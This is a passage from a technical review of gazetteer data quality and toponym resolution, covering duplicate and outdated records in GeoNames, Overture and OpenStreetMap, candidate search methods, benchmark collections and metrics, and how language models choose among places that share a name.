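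Writing systems cause further gaps. GeoNames stores each name both in its usual form and without accents (field list reproduced by Who's On First, 2019). GADM has separate fields for the official name in Latin letters, the official name in a script such as Arabic or Chinese, and variants (full list published by GADM), but these fields may be empty for a particular village. In Belarusian and Finnish, a place name's ending also changes with its role in the sentence, so a gazetteer may list the place but not the form used in a text.

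Places also change, so ideally each name would carry dates. A well-known standard from the Alexandria Digital Library, an early digital gazetteer, required gazetteers to mark every name as former, current or proposed, but it never became the norm. GADM has fields for when an area's data began and ceased to be valid, but the start date defaults to "Unknown".

Closures are probably the bigger problem for travellers, because a closed restaurant still passes a simple existence check. *Using Persistent Homology to Analyze Access to Heterogeneous-Quality Resources and Heterogeneous-Severity Nuisances* gives an idea of the scale.

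That 2026 study checked a list of Chicago bars and pubs from OpenStreetMap against Google Places. The researchers lost about 200 entries this way, which they attributed mainly to outdated OpenStreetMap data. They manually restored 19 others after finding that the bars had changed names or moved.

Commercial lists have the same problem. In April 2026 Overture was preparing to add about 350,000 American restaurants and shops from a data company called BrightQuery. Popovic and colleagues estimated that 57% of them were open, 31% were closed and 12% were junk. A system that ignored the status field would have sent many people to closed businesses. The percentages describe one batch and may not hold for the nearly 17 million BrightQuery records that Overture now includes.

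### Records that are wrong

Duplicates are the most common fault and usually the least harmful. While matching place names for *Extracting and Aggregating Hierarchical Toponyms in Abstracts of Scientific Articles*, Ren, Bai and Pereira Roders found that GeoNames has two records for Medan, "Medan" and "Kota Medan". "Kota Medan" is the formal administrative unit but does not list "Medan" among its names. The "Medan" record has the name but not the administrative status, so most of the city's districts don't have it as a parent. A program that finds "Medan" by name and then checks whether a district belongs to it may wrongly get a no.

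Some duplicates are deliberate. GNIS has one record for "City of Denver", the legal unit, and another for "Denver", the built-up area people think of as Denver, which may extend past the legal boundary. GeoNames has separate records for many British villages and the parishes named after them.

Overture's duplicates arise because several companies describe the same shop. To merge them, Overture picks out pairs of nearby records that could match, then uses a trained classifier to score each pair on name, address, phone number, website, category and distance. It groups matching pairs into clusters and treats each cluster as one place. If A matches B and B matches C, all three become one place, so a single wrong match can merge two real shops. Overture publishes one record from each cluster without combining details from the others, so a phone number that appears only in a discarded record is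 lost.

Overture found that its earlier system missed many duplicates, especially when the records were more than 100 metres apart. It introduced a better system in July 2026, but its guide still warns of duplicates, missing details and "a high junk rate".

Misplaced coordinates do more damage to a system that computes distances. GeoNames often cuts coordinates off at the whole minute, as it does for Medan. Ahlers found this fault in 6% of populated places in Denmark, 56% in Norway and 74–76% in Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Some villages in the Faroe Islands were placed up to 25 kilometres out to sea. Popovic and colleagues show stranger errors in Overture, including 348 Indian car manufacturers in Africa and a rectangle of supposed game publishers around a place called Dansville.

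Other false entries are intentional. Fraudsters list businesses that don't exist, or aren't at the stated address, to attract customers' calls. A name lookup cannot detect these because it only checks whether a listing exists.

Mapmakers have invented places too. In the early twentieth century the American company General Drafting put a made-up hamlet called Agloe on its road map of New York State to catch competitors who copied its work. Somebody later opened a store there and took its name from the map, so for a time something called Agloe did exist. Argleton, a settlement that Google Maps once showed in fields near Aughton in Lancashire, seems to have been an accident. Online directories that used the same data assigned real local businesses to it. Sandy Island, between Australia and New Caledonia, appeared on charts and in digital coastline data until an Australian research ship sailed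 there in 2012 and found deep water.

Checking a second database might not have exposed Sandy Island, because mapmakers copy from one another. Ahlers points out that two gazetteers with the same faulty source will agree. GeoNames draws on GNIS for the United States and on a sister database for most other countries, so finding a place in both GeoNames and its source is little better evidence than finding it in one. An OpenStreetMap record is more independent if the volunteer who added it has walked past the place and did not copy the record from elsewhere.

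### Could a model's inventions become records?

There seems to be no well-documented case of an open map database accepting a place that a language model invented, though getting one accepted would not be hard. GeoNames lets registered users add places, and Overture takes in listings from social media and company websites. If someone read the Tasmania Tours article and made a Facebook page for Weldborough Hot Springs, the page might eventually become a record, and a lookup would then confirm the place the model invented. A low confidence score might keep the record out of results, but only in systems that use the score.

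Language models already contribute indirectly to the data. Overture trains its matching classifier partly on labels from two models, which judge whether a pair of records describes the same place. A person decides when the models disagree, but Overture accepts their answer automatically when they agree, so an error both models make can enter the training labels. Such errors could split or merge real places, but they don't create new ones.

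### The gulf with two names

A record can also describe a place correctly but use a name that people dispute. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the US government to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. On 7 February the Secretary of the Interior ordered the Board on Geographic Names to make the change immediately (USGS, 2025). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which keeps the US database of foreign place names, made the same change and announced it on 11 February (NGA, 2025).

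Private map companies were free to ignore this. FlowingData's *Gulf of Mexico changes to Gulf of America* (2025) found the new name on Google Maps and the old one on Apple Maps on the evening of 10 February. Apple and Microsoft's Bing later changed their labels, while MapQuest refused, according to *Gulf of Mexico naming controversy*. Google intentionally shows different names depending on the device's location settings, so the same query can return different answers.

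OpenStreetMap can store a place's common, official and alternative names in separate fields. In the forum thread *Gulf of America*, one volunteer expected the government's choice to determine the official name and hoped the dispute would not affect the common name. The thread also describes the alternative-name field as little more than a list of search keywords.

NGA's record for the Gulf of Mexico now has "Gulf of America" as its main name and keeps "Gulf of Mexico" and two Spanish forms as variants. NGA stores the Spanish name under the same feature identifier, −1506402, and at the same coordinates, so a search for any of these names should find the same body of water. If the agency had deleted the variants, a program that checked names against its data could have flagged the Gulf of Mexico as an invented place. The variants don't determine which name an answer should use, and a system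 that simply copies the main-name field will write "Gulf of America" for a reader in Veracruz, Mexico.

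## Finding candidate records for a name

A gazetteer search can miss the right record because the name in the text may differ from every name in that record. A looser search finds more of the right records but also returns more false matches.

### From exact to approximate spelling

A search usually begins by normalising the place name and all the gazetteer's names, or rewriting them in one standard form to remove trivial differences. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method for LinkedIn's people search. The program strips accents from Latin letters, converts everything to lower case and replaces punctuation with spaces, so "São Paulo" and "SAO-PAULO" both become "sao paulo". Normalising also creates some false matches, since Cañada, a common Spanish place name, becomes "canada".

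Exact matching then looks for an identical name. It is fast, and most of its false matches are places that share the name, but it misses many names in messy text. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Geographical Candidate Selection through Toponym Matching*, Coll Ardanuy, Hosseini and colleagues (2020) worked with scanned British newspapers from 1780 to 1870. Of the 509 different toponyms, 167 were in the gazetteer but not under an exactly matching name. Scanning errors such as "iHancfircter" for Manchester caused 111 of these failures, and spelling variants such as "Leipsic" for Leipzig caused 26. Language models rarely garble names like this, so exact matching should miss fewer names in a chatbot's answers.

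Some names have nothing in common with the official one. Comparing spellings won't connect "pink city" with Jaipur, so the gazetteer has to list the nickname. Li and colleagues tested tens of thousands of alternative names that were missing from their table of exact names. The right record came first for 2.2% of them, and for 93.7% once the researchers added the names to the table. This improvement is close to automatic, since the test uses the names just added, but it shows how completely exact matching depends on somebody having listed the name. Longer lists of names also create more collisions. For example, "LA" usually means Los Angeles, but La is a place in Ghana.

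The next step is to allow spelling differences. The standard measure is Levenshtein distance, the number of single letters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. Zhang and Bethard (2023), in *Improving Toponym Resolution with Better Candidate Generation, Transformer-based Reranking, and Two-Stage Resolution*, built a system called GeoNorm that tries six searches of GeoNames in order and stops as soon as one returns anything:

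1. The toponym is identical to a listed name, ignoring spaces.
2. It is within two edits of a listed name.
3. It shares at least one run of three characters with a listed name.
4. It shares a whole word with a listed name.
5. It matches the capital letters of a listed name, as "NYC" does for New York City.
6. It matches a country code.

GeoNorm then sorts the records by population and keeps the largest places.

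The order matters because "Austria" is only two edits away from "Australia". With exact matching first, "Austria" finds Austria, while the misspelling "Australa" still finds Australia. But this works only because Austria has a record. Without one, the second search would return Australia, and a village missing from the gazetteer can be mismatched in the same way.

The third search lets almost any record through. If it works exactly as described, "Weldborough Hot Springs" would match Beijing because both names contain "ing", and the sort by population would then favour Beijing. The actual software may be stricter.

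Edit distance also gives every letter the same weight, so a long generic word can outweigh the part of a name that identifies the place. When Coll Ardanuy and colleagues used it to search for "corregimiento de Tarija", a district mentioned in a seventeenth-century chronicle, it returned "corregimiento de Tunja". Their own program, DeezyMatch, returned "Departamento de Tarija". DeezyMatch is a small neural network trained on pairs of names, some of which refer to the same place. In letters and reports from the American Civil War, its first match was right 93% of the time, against 92% for edit distance, and it took under 5 minutes where edit distance took 308. On the scanned newspapers, edit distance was more accurate, with 92% against DeezyMatch's 85%.

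Neither method is much use when the two names are in different scripts. *Symphonym* (Gadd, 2026) compares names by sound, using a network that covers 36 writing systems. In a test with 21 candidates for each name, it ranked the right one first for 95.9% of pairs in different scripts, compared with 6.4% for the best spelling measure. Within the Latin alphabet, it scored 85.0%, lower than the 90.9% for ordinary spelling comparison.

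The system's first version accepted 70.5% of random anagrams of the name being searched for, because nothing in its training had made the order of letters matter. Gadd added scrambled names to the training as examples of non-matches, and the figure fell to 5.0%. Other errors are harder to remove. The system accepts pairs that score at least 0.7, so it would offer Ghana as a candidate for China (0.932) and reject Londres, the French name, as a candidate for London (0.474), and a higher threshold would not fix this.

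### Keywords and text vectors

BM25, a standard formula in search engines, ranks records by the words they share with the query:

score(q, r) = Σ idf(w) · f(w, r) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(w, r) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |r| / avg)]

The sum runs over the words w in the query q. The term f(w, r) is the number of times w occurs in the text of record r, |r| is the length of that text, and avg is the average length. The weight idf(w) is larger for rarer words. Li and colleagues set the constants k₁ and b to 1.2 and 0.75. "Weldborough" must be in very few records, whereas "hot" and "springs" are in many, so a BM25 search for the Tasmanian springs would probably rank the village first, which is a false match even though it is the most sensible one available.

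An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding, the kind of number list that the restaurant study used to compare names. Encoders can in principle match names that share no words. Li and colleagues compared several methods on 860,582 alternative names from GeoNames, after removing each name from its own record:

| Method | Right record first | Right record in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.6% | 3.2% |
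| BM25 | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| Shared runs of 3–5 characters | 10.6% | 21.3% |
| Encoder with no training on places | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Same encoder, trained on place names | 11.7% | 20.8% |

All the scores are low because the test keeps only names that the record does not list. Over a quarter of these names shared no runs of characters with the record, and 29.5% belonged to more than one place. Ordinary searches are much easier, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the scores.

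The untrained encoder did worse than BM25. Training an encoder helps more than making it bigger. On LinkedIn's own queries, with a language model judging the matches, an untrained encoder with 8 billion parameters put a good match in the top five 28% of the time, while a trained one with 0.6 billion did so 89% of the time. But when a name closely resembled one in the record, the trained encoder put the right record first in 26.4% of cases, while counting shared runs of characters did so in 33.9%.

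This is a good reason to run both kinds of search and merge the results. *Tatarstan Toponyms* (2026) reports near-perfect recall from a hybrid method and attributes the remaining errors to faulty data. But it covers a single region of Russia, where a name matches far fewer records than it would in a world gazetteer.

### The test collections

Most research on toponym resolution uses the same few collections of English texts in which people or programs have marked each place name and its location. The sizes below come from Horde-Vo and colleagues.

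| Collection | Texts | Marked names | Main skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-Global Lexicon (LGL) | 588 articles from 78 newspapers | About 5,000 | American local news, small places, many shared names |
| GeoVirus | 229 Wikinews articles from 2017 | About 2,000 | Disease outbreaks only |
| TR-News | 118 news articles from 36 sources | About 1,000 | Small sample |
| WikToR | 5,000 Wikipedia articles | About 25,000 | Places chosen because they share names |

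A fifth collection, GeoWebNews, has 200 articles from 200 news sites around the world. The median population of its places is about 3.5 million, compared with 207,000 for LGL, according to *RACCOON* (Lin, Joshi and colleagues, 2025).

Scores from different test collections are hard to compare because some collections contain many more ambiguous names than others. *Automatic Construction of a Large-Scale Corpus for Geoparsing Using Wikipedia Hyperlinks* (2024) notes that collections such as LGL and WikToR deliberately include many ambiguous names because these test a system efficiently. International news is far easier. *Are We There Yet?* (2020) concludes that the problem is probably solved for well-formatted articles about prominent places, where choosing the most populous candidate already works well.

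The test collections largely omit the places a traveller asks about. When *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* (2018) tested systems on GeoWebNews, it left out street names, buildings and festival venues, about 8% of the total, because GeoNames had no entry for them. The collections also contain only real places, so a system could score perfectly on all of them and still accept every invented name. Catching invented names requires other measures, which a later section covers.

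### Measuring distance and country

Suppose a collection has N names. For the i-th name, let pᵢ be the correct location and p̂ᵢ the location that the system returns, and let d be the distance between them in kilometres. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The usual measures are then

accuracy within 161 km = (1/N) · Σ 1[d(p̂ᵢ, pᵢ) ≤ 161]

mean error distance = (1/N) · Σ d(p̂ᵢ, pᵢ)

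right-country score = (1/N) · Σ 1[pᵢ lies in the same country as p̂ᵢ]

The 161-kilometre limit is equal to 100 miles. It is generous for small places, because a system that answered "Launceston" for Weldborough would count as correct. Coll Ardanuy and colleagues used 10 kilometres instead. For large places, even 161 kilometres can be too strict, because a single point has to represent the whole area. Two of their sources placed Chile at points almost 500 kilometres apart, both within the country.

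The mean depends heavily on a few huge errors. If one answer in 100 is 16,000 kilometres off and the rest are perfect, the mean error is 160 kilometres. Halterman (2023), in *Mordecai 3*, reports a median error of zero on every collection tested, but a mean of 734 kilometres on TR-News. Some researchers therefore also average the logarithms of the errors, which gives the largest errors less influence. They call this measure the area under the curve.

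The right-country score ignores distance altogether. It gives full credit for placing a Maine village in California.

### Why search limits everything after it

The step that chooses a record can only choose from the list it receives. Overall accuracy is therefore a product:

accuracy = (share of names whose right record is in the list) × (share of those for which the system then chooses it)

If the candidate list contains the right record 95% of the time and the system chooses it in 96% of those cases, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2%. Perfect choices would raise accuracy only to 95%.

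Zhang and Bethard's results make it possible to see which step loses more. The last column here is the overall accuracy divided by the share in the list:

| Collection | Right record in top 20 | Right record finally chosen | Implied accuracy of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGL | 96.2% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| TR-News | 96.5% | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| GeoWebNews | 86.6% | 82.8% | 95.6% |

On GeoWebNews, the search missed 13.4% of the names, and choosing among the candidates lost fewer than 4 more percentage points, so a better method of choosing could hardly help. On LGL, the search found nearly everything, but the choice between places with the same name was wrong about one time in six.

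A longer candidate list raises the limit on accuracy because it includes the right record more often. Halterman also searched GeoNames, and the right record was missing from the first 50 results for 5.9% of names in LGL and 8.1% in TR-News. With the first 500 results, those shares fell to 3.4% and 1.1%. However, a longer list slows the search and adds wrong records to choose from, and it can still miss the right one. In a search of about a million names, Gadd's system had the right answer among its first 200 results only 49% of the time, and many of the misses were difficult historical names.

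How a system shortens the list of candidates also matters. GeoNorm and RACCOON, the system that Lin and colleagues built, both keep the most populous places. This rule suits international news but works badly for trailheads and hot springs, which have no population. Lin and colleagues found that RACCOON did worse on LGL with this rule than without it, and that it could overlook small places whose names contain common words such as "North".

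Supplying candidates can make a model less accurate when the right record is not among them. RACCOON gives GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the article and up to 20 candidates from GeoNames. On LGL its mean error was 284 kilometres, compared with 204 for the same model without the gazetteer. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ungrounded model answered for about 3,000 names and RACCOON for about 4,400. But Lin and colleagues checked errors by hand and found that RACCOON could be completely wrong when the right record was not on the list, whereas the ungrounded model was good at finding the general area.

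A system might avoid this by rejecting every candidate when none fits. Halterman trained Mordecai 3 with an option to choose none of the candidates, partly on examples where the right record was already missing or had been deliberately removed. When the right record was missing, the system correctly chose none in 40% of cases on LGL and 55% on GeoWebNews. An invented place never has a right record, so these figures suggest that such a system would link many invented names to real places, although Halterman did not test invented names.

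### Searching freely or down the hierarchy

In the most recent large comparison of search methods, presented in November 2026, Horde-Vo and colleagues tested whether an encoder that has learned about places from ordinary text still needs a gazetteer's structure to find the right record.

The gazetteer combined GADM with a list of seas and had 51,249 places: 7 continents, 263 countries, 3,661 provinces, 47,217 "cities" and 101 seas. The labels are loose, since a "city" is a department in France and a local government area in Australia. Each place had two descriptions. One used a fixed template to give the place's name, parent area and neighbours, and the other came from Wikipedia where a suitable article existed.

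The researchers tested five encoders with between 22 million and 600 million parameters: MiniLM, ColBERTv2, BGE, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3. They used all five as published, with no further training. The query was the place name with a 50-word window from the text.

In the free search, the program compared the query with every place and returned the closest. In the hierarchical search, it compared the query with the continents and kept the 3 closest. It then looked only at countries in those continents and kept 20, then at provinces in those countries and kept 50, then at cities in those provinces and kept 100. The answer was the closest match among everything kept, so it could be a country or province when no city fitted well.

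BGE gained the most in finding the right country. These are its scores with the template descriptions, with the free search first and the hierarchical search second:

| Collection | Right country | Within 161 km | Mean error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoVirus | 0.26 → 0.84 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 3,600 → 1,400 |
| LGL | 0.27 → 0.71 | 0.22 → 0.35 | 1,800 → 2,500 |
| TR-News | 0.26 → 0.74 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 3,000 → 2,200 |
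| WikToR | 0.47 → 0.64 | 0.43 → 0.34 | 2,000 → 3,000 |

The hierarchy helped almost every encoder find the right country. The paper mentions one exception, Qwen3 on LGL, where the score fell from 0.35 to 0.24, but its results show another, Qwen3 on WikToR. However, the hierarchical search increased the mean distance error in 19 of 20 comparisons on LGL and WikToR, across five encoders and two kinds of description, and left it unchanged in the other. Qwen3's mean error on LGL rose from 2,300 to 6,600 kilometres.

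On LGL, BGE found the right country far more often with the hierarchical search than with the free search, yet its average error was larger. This is partly because the free search's mistakes were fairly close. It missed the right country for 73% of names, but its mean error across all names was 1,800 kilometres, so those misses cannot have averaged more than about 2,500 kilometres. The hierarchical search chose the wrong country less often, but those errors must have been much larger.

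Horde-Vo and colleagues suggest that the encoders represent intermediate areas such as provinces poorly. An article quoted by Zhang and Bethard mentions flooding in "Becker, Clay, and Douglas" and the Minnesota State Patrol. A free search can match Clay County's description directly. A hierarchical search reaches it only if it keeps North America, the United States and Minnesota in successive rounds. If it drops Minnesota, it loses all the state's counties, and if it drops North America, it can only return places on other continents. The success rates multiply, so if each of three rounds kept the right area 95% of the time, the right county would still be available only 86% of the time.

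Allowing a larger area as an answer may also contribute. "United States" is the right country for a village in Maine, but the centre of the country is well over 2,000 kilometres away.

With Wikipedia descriptions, BGE found the right country for 91% of the names in GeoVirus and 87% of those in LGL, the best results in the experiment. The researchers think the encoders were trained on many of these articles and partly memorized them. If so, the advantage should shrink for places without an article, which include most small places.

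The experiment has some limits that affect how far its results apply:

- Frozen encoders show what general training provides. They do not show what is possible with training on places, which nearly tripled the share of right records in first place in the test by Li and colleagues. CamCoder, an older model trained to find locations, placed 76% of LGL names within 161 kilometres, while the best frozen encoder reached 49%.
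- The gazetteer stops at areas roughly the size of a county or department. About 41% of the names in LGL are small settlements, so the best available answer is often the surrounding area, whose centre may be too far away to count as correct. This was deliberate, because the researchers wanted to test understanding rather than the matching of identical names, but it lowers the distance scores.
- Some 17.1% of the places share their name with another place in the gazetteer. In the United States, 55.6% of the places share a name with another American one. LGL is mostly American news, so it suffers most.

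Lin and colleagues used the hierarchy more sparingly and had better results. In RACCOON, the language model is first given the whole article and predicts a country for each toponym, and a BM25 search then uses that country to narrow the candidates. Without this step, the mean error on LGL rose from 284 to 525 kilometres and the right-country score fell from 97.9% to 94.6%. RACCOON searched all of GeoNames and used a much larger model, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, a single constraint from a model given the whole article looks safer than several in a row from an encoder given 50 words.

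## Choosing the right record among places that share a name

OpenStreetMap has nearly 400 places called Victoria Park, as Hu, Kersten and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toponym resolution leveraging lightweight and open-source large language models and geo-knowledge*. These places include parks in east London and in London, Ontario, and a neighbourhood in Los Angeles. A search can return all of them, but the system then has the harder job of choosing the right one.

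Small places tend to have more namesakes than towns do. *Towards efficient and accessible geoparsing of U.K. local media* (Bisiani, Gulyas and Heravi, 2025) searched for candidate matches for place names from British local news, within the United Kingdom only. Towns and administrative areas had 3.8 candidates on average, while buildings, roads and other built features had 14.9.

### Three older rules

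Many older systems choose with simple rules, such as the population rule, which picks the candidate with the most inhabitants. It is usually right about "Paris" in international news, but it can never choose Paris, Texas. It would also choose a neighbourhood called Victoria Park over any park with that name, because parks have no inhabitants. Hu and colleagues found that the rule placed 72% of the names in TR-News within 161 kilometres of the right location, but only 22% of those in WikToR, a collection of shared names.

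The proximity rule picks the combination of candidates with the shortest distances between them, on the assumption that the places in a text lie near one another. It correctly puts Sydney in Nova Scotia when Halifax is in the same sentence. But a program that used only this rule would put the flight in "She flew from London to Paris" in Canada, because the London and Paris in Ontario are about 75 kilometres apart, much closer together than the two capitals.

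Another rule assumes that a name keeps one meaning throughout a document. Bisiani and colleagues used it when they labelled their articles by hand, which left them 925 names to resolve instead of 1,313. But the rule fails on "Auschwitz" in the testimonies of Holocaust survivors. As Nanomi Arachchige, Sumanathilaka and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toponym Resolution*, survivors may use the name both for the town where they arrived and for the camp that held them. A program that follows the rule would give both places the same record.

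Bisiani and colleagues consider the population rule a poor fit for local news, which is full of small places. They think the other two rules suit it better, because a local paper mostly covers one area. Those two rules should also suit a chatbot's answer about a single region, but not a list of the world's best hot springs.

### Writing out the full reference

Hu and colleagues replaced these rules with a language model. Given the text, the model writes the place name with the areas that contain it, such as "Paris, Texas, United States". A geocoder, a service that turns names and addresses into coordinates, then looks up the result.

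One of their examples is a local news story in which police in a place called Hurricane find two missing teenagers under a railway bridge. The passage never gives the state, and GeoNames has a Hurricane in Utah, another in West Virginia and a Lac Hurricane in Quebec, among others. However, the story also cites a Putnam County dispatcher. Several states have a Putnam County, including New York and Indiana, but the Hurricane in West Virginia is in that state's Putnam County. The right reference is therefore "Hurricane, Putnam County, West Virginia, United States", which GeoNames can turn into coordinates. The population rule would have wrongly chosen Hurricane in Utah and Putnam County in New York.

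The researchers trained several small open models on 4,291 examples of this kind, nearly all from the LGL collection of local news. A 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral performed best. Models without this training sometimes wrote ambiguous references like "Paris, United States". The researchers also tried training a model to write coordinates directly, but the coordinates were inaccurate or changed from one attempt to the next.

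The lookup tries GeoNames, then Nominatim, which searches OpenStreetMap, and then the commercial service ArcGIS, stopping at the first result. GeoNames and Nominatim are strict. Nominatim could not find "Bantam, Litchfield County, Connecticut, United States", which is correct, but found Bantam without the county. ArcGIS accepts looser matches and is sometimes wrong as a result. It placed the province "Zhejiang, China" at a village of the same name in another province. Adding ArcGIS to the other two still raised the Mistral model's accuracy within 161 kilometres from 0.86 to 0.91.

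Some of that gain comes from repairing the model's mistakes. For example, the model wrote "Dean Woods Road, Metcalfe County, Kentucky, United States", but the road is in Adair County. GeoNames and Nominatim found nothing, while ArcGIS returned a location near the real road. This tolerance helps when the road is real, but ArcGIS would probably also return coordinates for an invented road in a real county. For a system meant to catch inventions, the empty results from GeoNames and Nominatim would have been more useful.

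The model made similar mistakes with other little-known places. It placed Kiri Kiri Prison, which is in Lagos, in "Auckland, New Zealand", and Bellamy, a community in Alabama, in Jefferson County, West Virginia. The names were real, but no place matched either full reference. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to gaps in the model's knowledge of geography. A method for choosing between real places can therefore produce invented ones, at least when the model works from memory.

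Natural features were harder to resolve than towns. Eight of the methods in the comparison resolved over 80% of administrative units, but only three resolved more than 70% of natural features such as rivers, beaches and hills. An older system that combines seven methods by voting did better on natural features than any of the small language models.

### Adding candidates to the prompt

Hu, Kersten and Klan published a new version in April 2025, in *Scalable Toponym Resolution with LLMs*. The prompt now includes up to 17 GeoNames candidates for each name, with exact matches first and larger places before smaller ones. The model also now resolves all the names in a text together, so it locates Hurricane and Putnam County in a single answer.

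The researchers tested it on 83,365 names in seven collections:

| System | How it chooses | Accuracy within 161 km |
|---|---|---|
| New version, Mistral 7B | Writes references with candidates in the prompt | 0.93 |
| 2024 version, Llama 2 70B | Writes references from memory | 0.93 |
| 2024 version, same Mistral 7B | Writes references from memory | 0.90 |
| Voting | Combines seven older methods | 0.84 |
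| GENRE | Writes the title of an existing Wikipedia page | 0.78 |
| BLINK | Compares the text with Wikipedia entries | 0.74 |

The 0.90 and 0.91 scores come from different releases of Mistral. The new method let a small model match one ten times its size, and it was about seven times faster than the 2024 version with the same base model.

GENRE and BLINK probably choose the right record more often than their scores suggest. Both link place names to Wikipedia entries, some of which have no coordinates. In at least the 2024 comparison, Hu and colleagues gave links to those entries the largest possible error, 20,039 kilometres, even if the entry was correct.

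The overall scores also depend heavily on two unusual collections. Old writings about the English Lake District supply 42% of the names, and WikToR's Wikipedia articles supply 30%. Modern news articles supply less than 5%. A Wikipedia article about a place usually states its region and country, so the model can often copy the answer, and the 2024 version scored 0.98 on WikToR. The Lake District is only about 50 kilometres across, so a system could put a waterfall in the wrong valley and still count as correct.

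A test on British news gives a better idea of the method's precision. Bisiani and colleagues sent names from 182 local articles to Hu's team, who ran the 2024 version on them. It placed 99% within 161 kilometres, 90% within 20 kilometres and 80% in the right local authority district. That would be good enough for sorting news by region, but less so for giving directions to a park.

Hu and colleagues report only the combined effect of their changes, so it is hard to tell which one produced the improvement in 2025. Bisiani and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which four small models with no special training had to name the district of each place. The models did better when the prompt listed the possible districts. But they did worse when it also listed the possible districts of the other places in the article, which was meant to help them apply the proximity rule. This suggests that the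 candidates contributed more to the improvement than the joint resolution did. However, a trained model may be better at using the other names, and the Hurricane example shows why they ought to help.

Letting GPT-4o-mini choose among up to 20 candidates, as RACCOON normally does, adds about five percentage points to accuracy within 161 kilometres. When Lin and colleagues gave the model only the most populous match from the search, accuracy fell by about that much in each collection, for example from 0.849 to 0.796 on LGL. So predicting the right country and taking the most populous match there was enough for roughly four names in five, even in local news.

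The ungrounded model had the smaller average error on LGL, but it left about a third of the names unanswered. If unanswered names count as failures, RACCOON located 84% of the names within 161 kilometres and the ungrounded model located 60%. This measure disadvantages the ungrounded model because it also had to find the names in the text, whereas RACCOON received them already marked.

Language models still show some of the population rule's bias towards famous places. *Beyond Single-Negative Preference* (2026), a study of historical texts, reports that models without special training often choose broader or more prominent entries. Duplicate or inactive database entries can also lead to wrong choices. In one German text, "Bartenstein" meant the East Prussian town that is now Bartoszyce, in Poland. Because of such entries, a model without special training chose the wrong Wikidata record, while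 a trained one chose the right one.

### When the right place is not on the list

In their 2025 prompt, Hu and colleagues warn the model that the correct address "might not be included among" the candidates and ask it to use its own geographic knowledge as well. This makes sense because a ranking by spelling and population can leave a small place out of the top 17. Bisiani and colleagues found that their models sometimes named the correct district when it was not among the options.

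An invented place is never on the list either, so a model following this prompt could reject every candidate for "Weldborough Hot Springs" and write "Weldborough Hot Springs, Tasmania, Australia", which looks like a resolved address. The lookup that follows offers some protection. The 2025 version uses only GeoNames and Nominatim, without ArcGIS, which matches more loosely, so a false address is more likely to return no result. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

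Other designs give the model less freedom. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) links names in historical texts to Wikidata, using a prompt that tells the model to choose from the candidates and to return an empty answer if none matches with high confidence. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) describes an agent, a model that can call tools repeatedly. The agent searches GeoNames, selects a record by its identifier and gives a reason for stopping. A program can easily check whether an identifier exists, which rules out an invented record but not a false match, such as Weldborough for the hot springs.

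A model that can reject every candidate may also reject the right one. In the British experiment, Google's Gemma 2 often rejected the available districts when the other models chose the right one. Comparing several models may be a better way to find doubtful cases. Bisiani and colleagues combined Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, and the most common answer was right for 87% of names. All three agreed on 68% of names, and 97% of those answers were right. A system that accepted only unanimous answers would leave about a third of the names without a record. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the place is invented, because models with similar training may choose the same real place with that name.

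### Country, state and county

When a geocoder repairs false references, the final score leaves out some of the model's errors. Welscher, Smith and colleagues therefore tested models without geocoders in *Should We Ask an LLM?* (2026). They took 4,381 names from LGL and asked nine open models of 3 to 42 billion parameters for each place's country, state and county, or the equivalent divisions outside the United States. They gave the models the article but no candidates, and worked out the correct answers by comparing each place's coordinates with GADM's boundaries.

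They scored each level separately, counting right, wrong and blank answers:

precision = right / (right + wrong)

recall = right / (right + blank)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when a model makes few errors and leaves few blanks. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored highest for country (0.99) and county (0.87), and Mistral's Magistral, with 24 billion, scored highest for state (0.92). The largest model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, scored lowest at every level, with 0.75 for country, 0.66 for state and 0.58 for county.

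Welscher and colleagues conclude that passing a model's county to a geocoder could do more harm than good. They did not test this, but the Bantam and Dean Woods Road cases support it. In one, a correct county stopped Nominatim from finding the place, and in the other, a wrong county stopped both strict geocoders from finding it. A system could leave the county out at first and add it only when the state contains several places with the same name.

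The models did especially badly on Gori, a municipality in the country of Georgia, missing it in 90% of 25 mentions on average. Welscher and colleagues suggest that the models confused the country with the American state. This is plausible, but the study defines a miss as a blank answer, and a model that placed Gori in the United States might be expected to name a wrong county instead. Some models may have written "Gori" as the name of the place and not repeated it as the municipality. The same behavior might explain why the models left the country blank for more than half of the names in Iran and Iraq.

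The scoring may also have missed some wrong answers. Models often write "Clay County" where GADM has only "Clay", so the researchers accepted any pair of names with a similarity of at least 50 out of 100. "Clay County" and "Clay" score 53, while "Hillsborough" and "Manchester" score 18. Both figures fit a simple formula:

similarity = 100 · 2 · (letters shared in the same order) / (total length of both names)

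By this formula, "Iran" and "Iraq" score 75, and "North Carolina" and "South Carolina" score 86, so the test would count either mix-up as correct. Such errors may be rare, but they are the kind the study set out to find, so the true scores could be a little lower. The results are also weak evidence about the rest of the world, because about 3,300 of the names are in North America.

### Town or camp

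Even the right county would not show which Auschwitz a survivor meant, because the town and the camp are next to each other, but the two differ in type. Nanomi Arachchige and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to label names in transcribed testimonies as camps, ghettos, streets, countries or cities, or other locations. The researchers call this toponym resolution, but they did not link the names to records. A system that does link them could use the label to discard the town's record when the speaker means the camp.

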